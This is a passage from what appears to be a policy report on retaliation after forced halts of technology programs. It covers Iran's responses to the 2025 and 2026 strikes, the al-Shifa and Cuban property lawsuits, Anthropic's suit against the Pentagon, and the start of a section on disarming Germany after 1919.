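Neither the law nor the higher enrichment directly harmed Israel or the United States, so both are closer to rebuilding than to retaliation, although Iranian leaders presented them partly as revenge. Both also came much faster than the cyberattacks. Iran already had the uranium, centrifuges and staff to enrich further, whereas hackers needed months to find a way into a foreign company. Iraq took years to build up a secret program after Osirak, but Iran expanded its own openly within days. Iran held more than 400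 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

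## Iran after the open attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran answered the American strikes with one salvo of missiles, which it warned of in advance. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at its neighbors, blocked the Strait of Hormuz and damaged commercial data centers. But the second attack threatened the rulers' survival as well as their nuclear program, so little of Iran's response in 2026 can be treated simply as retaliation for damage to that program.

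### The Twelve-Day War of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. It bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites and killed several of Iran's most senior commanders and at least nine nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a nuclear site in Isfahan. A ceasefire ended the fighting on 24 June.

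Iran fired back at Israel from the first day. By Israeli counts it launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones, which killed about 30 people. Around 1,000 people died in Iran.

Iran treated the United States very differently. On 23 June it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East, after giving Qatar notice. The Americans had already moved most of their aircraft. One missile damaged a dome housing communications equipment, and nobody died. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the number of missiles matched the number of bombs the United States had dropped on the nuclear sites. President Trump called the response weak, thanked Iran for the early notice and announced a ceasefire within hours.

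Iran's most lasting response was to shut out the IAEA. Parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into effect a week later. Iran later let inspectors into sites that had not been attacked, but not into the bombed ones. It demanded that the agency first write rules for inspecting facilities after a military attack. Iran also complained that the agency's board had found it in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked.

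Shutting out the inspectors left Israel and the United States unsure what they had destroyed, though it did them no direct harm. The UN nuclear agency could no longer verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*).

### The war of 2026

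The Iranian government was much weaker by the time of the second attack. UN sanctions had returned in September 2025, the currency collapsed in December, and in January the security forces killed thousands of protesters. American officials gave several reasons for going to war, including regime change and keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. As in 2025, the attack came while Iran and the United States were negotiating.

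| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel launch hundreds of air strikes and kill Khamenei. Iran fires at Israel, American bases and Gulf states the same day |
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire begins after 39 days of fighting |
| 13 April | Talks in Islamabad fail, and the United States blockades Iran's ports |
| 17 or 18 June | Both governments sign a memorandum to end the war |
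| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses after Iran attacks commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz |
| 17 August | The 60 days set aside for a final agreement run out |

In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in March, and the American blockade continued. Talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi as saying the Americans had "betrayed the process mid-negotiation" every time Iran had talked to them. He added that the path of diplomacy was not closed.

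### Attacks on the Gulf states

Iran launched most of its missiles and drones at countries that had not attacked it. The Saudi newspaper Arab News, in *GCC received 83% of Iran’s missiles and drones* (2026), counted 4,391 launched at the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council in the first weeks of the war. These made up 83% of the total, and the other 17% were launched at Israel. The Turkish news agency Anadolu counted 6,413 aimed at seven Arab countries over 41 days, according to Global Village Space's *Iran targeted 7 Arab countries with 6,413 missiles, drones*.

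Air defenses stopped most of Iran's retaliatory strikes. In its *Middle East Overview* (2026), ACLED, a group that records political violence, counted more than 660 incidents and at least 41 deaths in the Gulf by 8 April. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that the American and Israeli offensive had killed more than 3,000 people.

Iran said that it was targeting American bases and interests, and that any country whose territory was used for attacks on Iran was a legitimate target. This explains much of its choice of targets, but not all of it. ACLED (2026) found that about 19% of Iran's attacks on Gulf states during the first phase of the war hit non-military infrastructure. *Iran's war against regional states*, published by an American think tank's Long War Journal, lists 2,819 missiles and drones launched at the United Arab Emirates, more than twice as many as at Kuwait, the second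 most targeted state. Oman reported only about 19 drones. ACLED attributes the difference to the Emirates' alignment with Israel and the United States and Oman's continued good relations with Iran.

Iran had hidden its part in the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, but it attacked the Gulf states openly in 2026. The UN Security Council condemned the strikes, so Iran lost some of the kind of sympathy that Iraq had won by not retaliating violently after the attack on its Osirak reactor. Gulf governments that had tried to prevent the war began urging the United States to keep fighting until it had seriously weakened Iran, and four of them eventually attacked Iran themselves.

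Iran probably hurt the United States more by blocking the Strait of Hormuz than by bombing its bases. The blockage caused a global fuel crisis and raised prices for Americans. In November, voters took control of Congress away from Trump's party, partly because of the war. The Pentagon estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war by that month. A halted state with a weaker navy than its enemy can still do great damage if it is next to something the whole world needs, such as a major shipping route.

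### Strikes on data centers

Drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, according to the company. On 1 March Amazon said that unidentified objects had caused a fire at one of its sites in the Emirates, and the next day it blamed drones. In a status post quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), it said that two facilities in the Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drones disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March. According to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a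 major American technology company's data center.

It is less certain that Iran aimed at the buildings, because a drone that lands nearby may have had another target. Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the American military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026), but Iran may have hit the site by chance and claimed it as a target afterwards. Iran was openly treating technology companies as targets at least by the time the Revolutionary Guards later announced that they would attack American companies in the region, naming Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta. A day after that announcement, another strike reportedly hit Amazon's site in Bahrain, though Amazon had not confirmed it when Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* appeared.

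Iran did not describe these strikes as retaliation for its own lost technology, and the sites ran ordinary websites and government services. But the strikes show how exposed data centers are. Iran, while under heavy bombardment, used drones to disable three of them within days in countries with modern air defenses. A halting actor that kept computing capacity abroad would have to defend it there. The AI chips that Patell and Guest suggest a state deposit abroad would also need defending, since a third party could destroy them.

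### The bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Before the attacks, Iran's policy was to stay within reach of a nuclear weapon without building one. Khamenei had forbidden nuclear weapons in a religious decree. The Israeli study *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (INSS, 2026) reports that one of his advisers, Ali Shamkhani, questioned the policy on Iranian television in October 2025. Shamkhani said that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defense minister, he would support building a bomb. He was expressing regret rather than announcing a decision, but few officials of his rank had said anything like it in public.

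The war of 2026 removed Khamenei and strengthened the argument for a deterrent. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) observed that Iran's case for weaponization might be growing, although Trump had said he went to war partly to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The same month, Iran refused to resume routine inspections, calling them "materially impracticable" under continuous attack, according to the state broadcaster (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). In October, Grossi was still urging Iran at a Security Council meeting to grant access, which he called its legal obligation (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

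Iranian politicians also threatened to withdraw Iran from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a member may do with three months' notice. Only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. On 19 September, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided and that its choice would depend on American behavior. He said Iran still abided by Khamenei's decree, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future", according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

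A day later Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal* (2026) reported that legislators had submitted a bill to leave the NPT. In November members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, joined the calls to reconsider membership (Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026)). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, a member of parliament, said the withdrawal bills were registered and his colleagues had the will to pass them, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine Profil.

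Parliament had not passed the bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Iran was still a member in early December 2026. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, so even a decision in the last week of November could not have taken effect before late February. Iran had not announced that it would build a nuclear weapon either. Russia and China had voted against the IAEA board's demand for access in June, but they did not support withdrawal. Melnikova (2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, cited their position as a reason not to expect withdrawal soon. Iran badly needed their support while it was under blockade.

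Like the enrichment to 60% in 2021, the threat to leave gave Iran something to trade. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad 2026) describes a shift from calculated latency, in which others knew roughly how close Iran was to a bomb, to calculated ambiguity, in which they have to guess. The absence of inspectors makes guessing harder, and nobody outside Iran can rule out that some of the uranium is already part of a secret weapons project. Iraq went further after Osirak, but it too learned to hide its work.

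### What Iranians said in surveys

Surveys taken after the attacks produced conflicting results about Iranians' views on the bomb. For *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025), interviewers called randomly selected landlines. The Dutch-registered foundation GAMAAN instead invited users of VPNs, tools that get around internet censorship, to fill in an anonymous form. It did this after each war, for its *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025) and for Maleki's *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (2026).

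| Survey | Date | Respondents | For nuclear weapons | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and colleagues | September and October 2025 | About 1,000, by telephone | 51% | 47% |
| GAMAAN | September 2025 | 30,372, online | 36% | 49% |
| Maleki | June 2026 | 31,450, online | 27% | 59% |

The telephone survey asked which kind of nuclear program people wanted, so its 47% combines those who wanted only nuclear power with the few who wanted no program. The online surveys asked whether Iran should build nuclear weapons.

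Both methods are biased. People may be afraid to contradict their government when a stranger calls. Around 61% told the interviewers that they felt free to voice unpopular opinions, but frightened people might say that too. VPN users probably dislike the government more than other Iranians do. GAMAAN weighted its answers to match the population, which reduced the statistical precision of the 31,450 responses from 2026 to that of about 6,200, but weighting by age or education cannot remove a political bias within each group.

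Trends within one survey series are more reliable than the levels of support it reports. In the telephone series, support for a bomb rose from 36% in 2022 to 47% in October 2024 and 51% a year later. Most of the rise came before the bombing of the nuclear sites, and the last four points could be due to chance, since each survey had a margin of error of about three points. A different survey, described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), had already found about 70% support in 2024. In the online surveys, support fell by nine points between September 2025 and June 2026. The killing of protesters in January may explain this, since people who feared their own government had less reason to want it to have nuclear weapons.

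None of this shows that the attacks made ordinary Iranians much keener on a bomb, though they did want the nuclear program back. In the telephone survey, 56% said Iran should expand its nuclear activities after the strikes, and another 28% said it should rebuild them. But in 2024, 80% had already said they would support rebuilding after an American attack. Seven in ten also liked the idea of a regional group that would share enrichment and renounce weapons.

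When GAMAAN asked respondents in 2025 which events of the war had deeply upset them, 73% named civilian casualties, 30% the killing of nuclear scientists, and 22% the destruction of nuclear facilities. The gap is large even allowing for the sample's politics, and it suggests that a halt causes far more public anger when it kills people than when it destroys equipment.

A divided public may also blame its own rulers. In Iran, the people who controlled the missiles held most of the grievance that matters for retaliation. In the same survey, 44% held the Islamic Republic responsible for starting the war and 33% blamed Israel. After the second war, 60% said they were pleased that it had weakened the government, and only 24% were upset by Khamenei's death.

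### Revenge for the nuclear strikes or a fight for survival

A response counts as retaliation if it would have happened even with no further attack coming. The salvo at Al Udeid comes closest to this. The United States had bombed three nuclear sites and signaled that it wanted to stop there, and Iran still fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. The salvo caused little harm and let both sides stop. The missiles at Israel are harder to classify, because Israel was still bombing Iran when Iran fired most of them, and Iran stopped when Israel did.

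In 2026 Iran's attacks again rose and fell with the war. ACLED (2026) found that attacks on the Gulf states dropped sharply after the April ceasefire and increased again after 18 June. It also reported that Iran struck energy sites in nearly every Gulf country on the day the ceasefire began, cutting Saudi oil output by 600,000 barrels a day, but justified this mainly by Israel's continuing attacks in Lebanon. In September, Rezaei's conditions for peace were an end to the fighting, the release of frozen Iranian money and the lifting of the blockade. These are the aims of a government trying to survive a war, and Iran would have had less reason to accept a ceasefire if it had been set on avenging its centrifuges.

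Some of the regime's supporters did want revenge, above all for Khamenei. Sixty-two percent of principlists, the regime's most loyal followers, told GAMAAN that the June memorandum did not serve the Iranian people. Maleki suggests that hard-liners saw it as a compromise with Khamenei's killers. Their government signed it anyway, less than four months after his death, but later broke the ceasefire by attacking ships.

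### Why the response of 2026 was so much larger

In 2025, Iran showed restraint only toward the United States and its Gulf partners, attacking just one base. It attacked them on the first day of the next war, and this change needs explaining.

Repeated attacks partly explain why Iran abandoned restraint. A limited response makes sense if it persuades the attacker to stop. After the United States had struck twice during negotiations, Iranian leaders had little reason to expect that a third round of restraint would work better, and Araghchi's complaint shows that they remembered both occasions. But repeated attacks alone had not led to open war before. Iran had responded to years of sabotage and assassination up to 2021 with cyberattacks, a few bombs and more enrichment.

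The deaths of Iran's leaders explain less of its wider retaliation in 2026 than one might expect. Israel also killed Iran's top commanders in June 2025, but Iran did not attack Gulf cities then. In 2026 it hit Saudi Arabia on the day Khamenei died, too soon for his successors to have planned a new campaign in response. Iran had prepared its forces to keep fighting if they lost their commanders, which could have made the retaliation hard to stop. But someone was still in control, because the large barrages ended with the April ceasefire.

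Many Iranians believed that restraint had invited more attacks. In the telephone survey, 55% said it had been a mistake not to retaliate for an Israeli strike on Iranian air defenses in October 2024, while 42% said it had been right. The question's wording included the argument that holding back had made Iran look weak, which may have raised the share who called it a mistake. A larger majority, 79%, wanted Iran to punish any violation of its territory, the highest share in six years. These answers date from before the second war, so they cannot be a justification made up afterwards. But they show only what the public thought, and Shamkhani regretted that Iran had no bomb, not that it had fired too few missiles, so it is plausible but unproven that Iran's leaders also believed restraint had invited attacks.

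The threat to the regime fits the evidence best. In June 2025 Iran's government could expect to stay in power if it stopped fighting, and a wider war with the United States would have endangered that. In February 2026 its enemies had killed its leader and spoken of overthrowing it, so it had much less to lose by attacking American partners and the oil trade. All these conditions changed at once, and two wars are too few to measure how much each one mattered. But Iran's retaliation for the American strike that was confined to nuclear sites damaged one American dome, while the war that also targeted the government was still going on nine months later.

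## Companies whose property was destroyed, seized or blacklisted

Companies can't respond with military force, so they mostly go to court when a government destroys or takes their property. The owner of a Sudanese medicine factory sued the United States after American missiles destroyed it in 1998. American companies are still suing over property that Cuba seized more than 60 years ago. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic sued the Pentagon for blacklisting it. None of these lawsuits has yet cost the government responsible much. The lawsuits' chances depended mainly on whether a law gave the owners a right to sue, and a legislature can create such a right decades after the injury.

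### The al-Shifa factory

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in North Khartoum, Sudan, and killed a night watchman. President Bill Clinton justified the strike by calling the factory a terrorist base, according to the D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court that later heard the owner's case. American officials said the factory had links to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and was helping to make nerve gas.

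The main physical evidence was a single soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. It contained EMPTA, which can be turned into the nerve agent VX, but the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons said that EMPTA could also have legitimate commercial uses. American officials did not know that Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman born in Sudan, had bought the factory a few months earlier.

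Investigators hired by Idris found no direct link between him and bin Laden, and a Boston University chemist he hired found no trace of EMPTA at the site. Because Idris paid for this work and the chemist took his samples after the missiles hit, their findings do not prove that the factory was harmless. But in 2004 the 9/11 Commission, an official American inquiry, reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

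The US Treasury had also frozen about $24 million that Idris kept in American bank accounts. He sued in February 1999. In May, when the government's answer to the court was due, the Treasury released the money without admitting a mistake. The government apparently did not want to defend its evidence before a judge, which it would have had to do to keep the accounts frozen.

Idris never got any money for the factory. He first sought compensation under the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. One court dismissed this claim and another upheld the dismissal in 2004, according to International Law Group's *Political Question*. His second lawsuit sought $50 million, according to JURIST's *DC Circuit dismisses suit against US for 1998 executive order* (2009). He accused the United States of destroying the factory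 without justification, failing to pay for it, and defaming its owners by linking them to bin Laden. The full D.C. Circuit dismissed the suit in June 2010, in an opinion by Judge Griffith (2010). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2011, more than 12 years after the strike.

### Why the courts refused to judge the strike

The D.C. Circuit relied on the political question doctrine, under which American courts decline to decide matters the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. A law review comment on the case, *Constitutional Law — Political Question Doctrine*, explains that the doctrine exists to keep judges from making "policy choices and value determinations" that belong to the other branches.

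In 2009 the judges treated Idris's factual claims as true, as courts do when deciding whether a lawsuit may go ahead, and still ruled against him. The full court then held that the foreign target of a strike "cannot challenge in court the wisdom of retaliatory military action", as quoted in the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America*. It rejected the defamation claim for a similar reason, since judges could not decide whether officials had told the truth about the factory without also deciding whether the strike was justified. No American court ever ruled on whether al-Shifa had anything to do with chemical weapons.

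Four of the judges agreed with the result but not with this use of the doctrine. One of them, Brett Kavanaugh, thought the claims were so weak that the court could dismiss them without it. Idris would still have lost under Kavanaugh's approach, but it would leave more room for a plaintiff who could point to a law that the government had broken.

Idris also faced the US government's immunity in its own courts. Nobody can sue it there without Congress's consent, and Congress's general consent to lawsuits over injury and damage does not cover losses suffered abroad. The owner of a foreign data center that American missiles destroyed would face the same two obstacles.

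The strike harmed the United States more by damaging the country's reputation than by prompting Idris's lawsuits. The 9/11 Commission thought criticism of the al-Shifa evidence, along with other factors, probably influenced later decisions about using force against bin Laden. Idris's lawyers and investigators contributed to that criticism, but journalists and members of Congress had begun asking questions within days of the strike.

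### American property in Cuba

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959, and over the next two years his government seized American-owned sugar mills, refineries, power companies, hotels and land. The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, a US government agency, later certified 5,913 claims worth about $1.9 billion. Companies accounted for most of that value, although individuals held most of the claims.

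Certification established how much each owner had lost, but it did not get anyone paid, because the two governments have never reached the settlement it was meant to prepare for. Cuba did settle with several other countries whose citizens had lost property, including France, Switzerland, Canada and Spain, by paying each government a lump sum. Cuba also has claims against the United States. In 1999 a Havana court ordered the US government to pay $181 billion for deaths and injuries that it blamed on American hostility. Each side's claims became a reason not to pay the other's, as happened with Iraq's claim over Osirak.

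In February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by an exile group from Florida. Within weeks, Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which turned the trade embargo on Cuba into law and let Americans sue anyone who knowingly used or profited from property Cuba had confiscated from them. Foreign governments objected because some of their companies were likely to be sued. President Clinton suspended the right to sue, and he and his successors renewed the suspension every six months or so until President Trump let the lawsuits begin in May 2019.

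The owners had lobbied for such a law, but it passed because of a dispute over airplanes, and they could use it because a later president wanted to put more pressure on Cuba. An unpaid claim is useful to a government that wants to punish the debtor for something else. A halting actor could therefore face old claims after the handover whenever it had a dispute with a country whose companies it had halted, even if those companies had stopped seeking payment long before.

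In the seven years after the lawsuits became possible, most were against private parties rather than Cuba, according to the law firm Steptoe's *ExxonMobil Prevails Before the Supreme Court in Landmark Helms-Burton Decision*. Cruise lines that had used Cuban docks, for example, were easier to sue than the Cuban state and had far more money within reach of an American court. Iranian hackers had chosen poorly defended companies for similar reasons. After a forced halt of AI projects, anyone who bought seized chips or rented a seized data center might be an easier target than the actor that seized them.

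### Sovereign immunity and the ruling of 2026

Cuba's state-owned companies had a defense that cruise lines lacked. Under sovereign immunity, one country's courts do not normally hear lawsuits against another country's government. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments and their agencies, with several exceptions, such as for certain kinds of commercial activity. The law firm Jones Day's *Supreme Court Holds That the Helms-Burton Act Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* (2026) explains that claims against Cuba under Helms-Burton would rarely fit any of these exceptions.

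The oil company Exxon Mobil sued anyway. Farah (2026) reports in *Supreme Court green-lights Exxon’s $1B suit against Cuba* that Exxon had lost a refinery, terminals, plants and service stations worth more than $70 million in 1960, and that the Cuban government later gave control of them to the state-owned company CIMEX. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Exxon. Wolfe, reporting for Reuters, quotes Justice Kavanaugh's opinion that the act eliminates "the sovereign immunity of Cuban agencies and instrumentalities". Owners who sue Cuban state companies under the act therefore no longer need to find an exception in the older law.

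The decision removed one of Cuba's defenses, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules LIBERTAD Act Eliminates Sovereign Immunity of Cuban Agencies* (2026) observes, but it did not award Exxon any money. Exxon still has to win its case in a lower court and then find assets to collect. Collecting may be hard because Cuba's economy is collapsing and its government's assets in the United States are largely frozen, according to the law professor Gómez's *US Supreme Court opens the courthouse door to lawsuits* (2026). A judgment might be most useful as leverage if the United States and Cuba ever negotiate a settlement.

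### How a legal claim grows

The commission added 6% simple interest a year to the claims it certified. Simple interest applies only to the original sum, called the principal, and not to interest that has already built up. A claim with principal *P* and yearly rate *r* is worth, after *t* years,

*A* = *P* × (1 + *r* × *t*)

At 6% simple interest, the $1.9 billion in Cuban claims grows by $114 million a year and reaches about $8.7 billion after 60 years ($1.9 billion × (1 + 0.06 × 60)). With compound interest, it would reach about $63 billion.

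Most of the losses date from 1960, so the claims can be compared with American consumer prices since then.

| Year | Claims with 6% simple interest | Sum needed to keep up with prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 1980 | $4.2 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 2000 | $6.5 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 2020 | $8.7 billion | $16.6 billion |

Between 1960 and 2020, the claims against Cuba more than quadrupled in dollars but lost nearly half of their purchasing power. A government that expects inflation may therefore gain by delaying payment, as long as the claim earns only simple interest and no court can make it pay.

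Helms-Burton lawsuits are more dangerous to the debtor because the act sets its own interest rate and lets owners with certified claims collect triple damages. This is how a loss of about $70 million became what Farah calls a $1 billion lawsuit, an increase that outpaced inflation over the same period.

Legal claims also outlast the people who first held them. The managers who ran Exxon's predecessor in 1960 have long since left, but today's shareholders can want the money without feeling any anger toward Castro. In the formula for expected retaliation, a company's *h* (harm) may therefore keep rising while its *g* (remaining grievance) falls. If a halting actor destroyed $100 billion worth of data centers, 6% simple interest would add $6 billion to the claim every year.

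### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The third case involves a government and an AI company but falls well short of a forced halt. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

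Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. When the deadline came, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. No other American company had received the label as of September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

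Anthropic could still develop AI and sell it to everyone else, but it feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation.

On 9 March Anthropic filed two cases, because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California it made five claims:

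- The government had punished it for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment.
- The government had given it no chance to respond beforehand, in violation of its right to due process.
- The president had exceeded his powers.
- The Pentagon had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to follow the law and give sound reasons for their decisions.
- Other agencies had imposed a penalty without legal authority when they cut off the company.

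Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit in Washington to review the designation made under the second law. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it asked the California court to declare the measures unlawful and stop them, but did not seek damages. Limiting the request in this way made the case easier to bring, because Congress has consented to lawsuits that seek such orders against federal agencies. It also shows that the company mainly wanted the measures lifted.

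### Support from rival companies' employees

On the day Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google, two of its main competitors, asked to file a brief supporting it. They acted in their personal capacities. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes them as 38 employees of major AI companies and cites their warning that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations, retired military officers and 149 former judges also supported Anthropic.

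OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. When a company loses a customer, its competitors have a reason to take the business, even if researchers feel loyal to their profession. A halt that stopped every developer would leave no competitor to profit, so the companies would have more reason to sue and lobby together than they had in 2026.

Anthropic also kept working with the government while suing it. In April it briefed senior officials on its new model, Mythos, and it later gave government partners access and helped them secure important software at no charge to national security customers. Earlier, chief executive Dario Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A company that hopes to win back a customer has little reason to retaliate, and doing so would hurt its own business. Halted AI companies might do the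 same if the actor that halted them remained a large buyer of technology, but they would have less to lose if the halt had already put them out of business.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation, with one official writing "we are very close here", which made little sense if it saw Anthropic as a saboteur. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

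The D.C. Circuit was more cautious. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that restrictions built into Claude had more than once kept it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating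 AI.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. The government's appeal against Lin's first order was also unresolved in October. So in early December 2026, Anthropic was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under one law, while Lin's ruling protected it from the broader ban on doing business with military contractors.

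### Would these doctrines protect a halting actor?

A state does not lose sovereign immunity by becoming weaker, so a halting state would still have it after the handover. But that immunity depends on the laws of the countries where the owners sue, and those laws can change. The US Congress gave owners a way around Cuba's immunity about 36 years after the seizures. Other parliaments could pass similar laws against a halting state, although a large state could still threaten to remove those countries' immunity in return.

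A state can sometimes regain its immunity from lawsuits by paying victims. Sudan lost much of its immunity in American courts after the United States listed it as a sponsor of terrorism, and victims of the 1998 embassy bombings won large judgments against it. In 2020 it agreed to pay $335 million to victims of terrorist attacks, and Congress restored most of its immunity.

Officials have weaker immunity than states. A serving head of government is generally immune from foreign courts, but a former one is immune only for official acts, and some courts make exceptions for the most serious crimes. In 1999 Britain's highest court ruled that Pinochet's status as a former head of state did not protect him from extradition over torture. A former official who had ordered the confiscation of chips would probably be immune, but immunity would be less certain if the order had been to kill researchers.

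A private developer that halted its rivals would have no sovereign immunity. It might claim to share a government's protection if it had acted on that government's orders, but the lone developer in Yudkowsky's argument could not. Every halted company could sue it, and a court could seize its offices, bank accounts and chips. The handover would therefore matter much more, legally, to a company than to a state.

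The political question doctrine would protect the United States in its own courts even after a handover, because it depends on which branch made a decision, not on how powerful that branch is now. Clinton had been out of office for more than nine years when the D.C. Circuit dismissed Idris's case. But the doctrine does not bind foreign courts, and it gives little protection against American companies that can base their claims on a law. The Pentagon invoked national security against Anthropic in wartime, and both courts still ruled on whether it had acted legally. The American government would probably have to defend a shutdown of domestic developers before an American judge, but it would probably never have to defend bombing a data center abroad there.

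A settlement in which the owners accept payment and give up their claims offers more lasting protection than either doctrine. Cuba ended its disputes with several countries this way. A halting actor could offer such payments before the handover, while it still had the money and the owners had few alternatives. The owners might later argue that they had signed under duress, so the payments would have to be generous enough to convince a court that the agreement was voluntary.

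## Germany after 1919 and Japan after 1945, when enforced bans ended

After each world war the victors banned technology in a defeated country, enforced the ban for several years and then withdrew. These are the closest precedents for a handover. Germany openly broke its ban 15 years after it took effect, and less than five years later was at war with Britain and France again. Japan became an ally of the United States, even though the US Army had dumped Japan's particle accelerators in the sea. But the two countries differed in so many ways that only some of the differences can be shown to have affected these outcomes.

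### The limits on German arms

The Treaty of Versailles came into force on 10 January 1920. It limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and the navy to 15,000 men with a few old ships. It abolished conscription and the General Staff, the officers who planned the army's campaigns. Germany could have no air force, tanks, submarines or poison gas, and no troops in the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. In 1929, by comparison, France had over 350,000 soldiers in Europe and Poland had over 250,000, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

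The Allies told Germany that its disarmament would lead to a general reduction of arms, and that they would open negotiations on this immediately. They never agreed on such a reduction. Burns and Urquidi doubt that this failure released Germany from its legal obligations, but they think it gave the Germans "a cogent moral argument" that disarming them alone was unjust.

### Inspection and withdrawal

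Three Allied commissions, for land, sea and air forces, checked that Germany carried out the terms. The largest, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. It could inspect and count, but had to ask the Allied governments to punish violations. German liaison officers sometimes failed to appear for a visit, which gave the officer in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry. A 1927 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, credits the Commission with destroying 50,000 guns, 100,000 machine guns and more than 14,000 airplanes.

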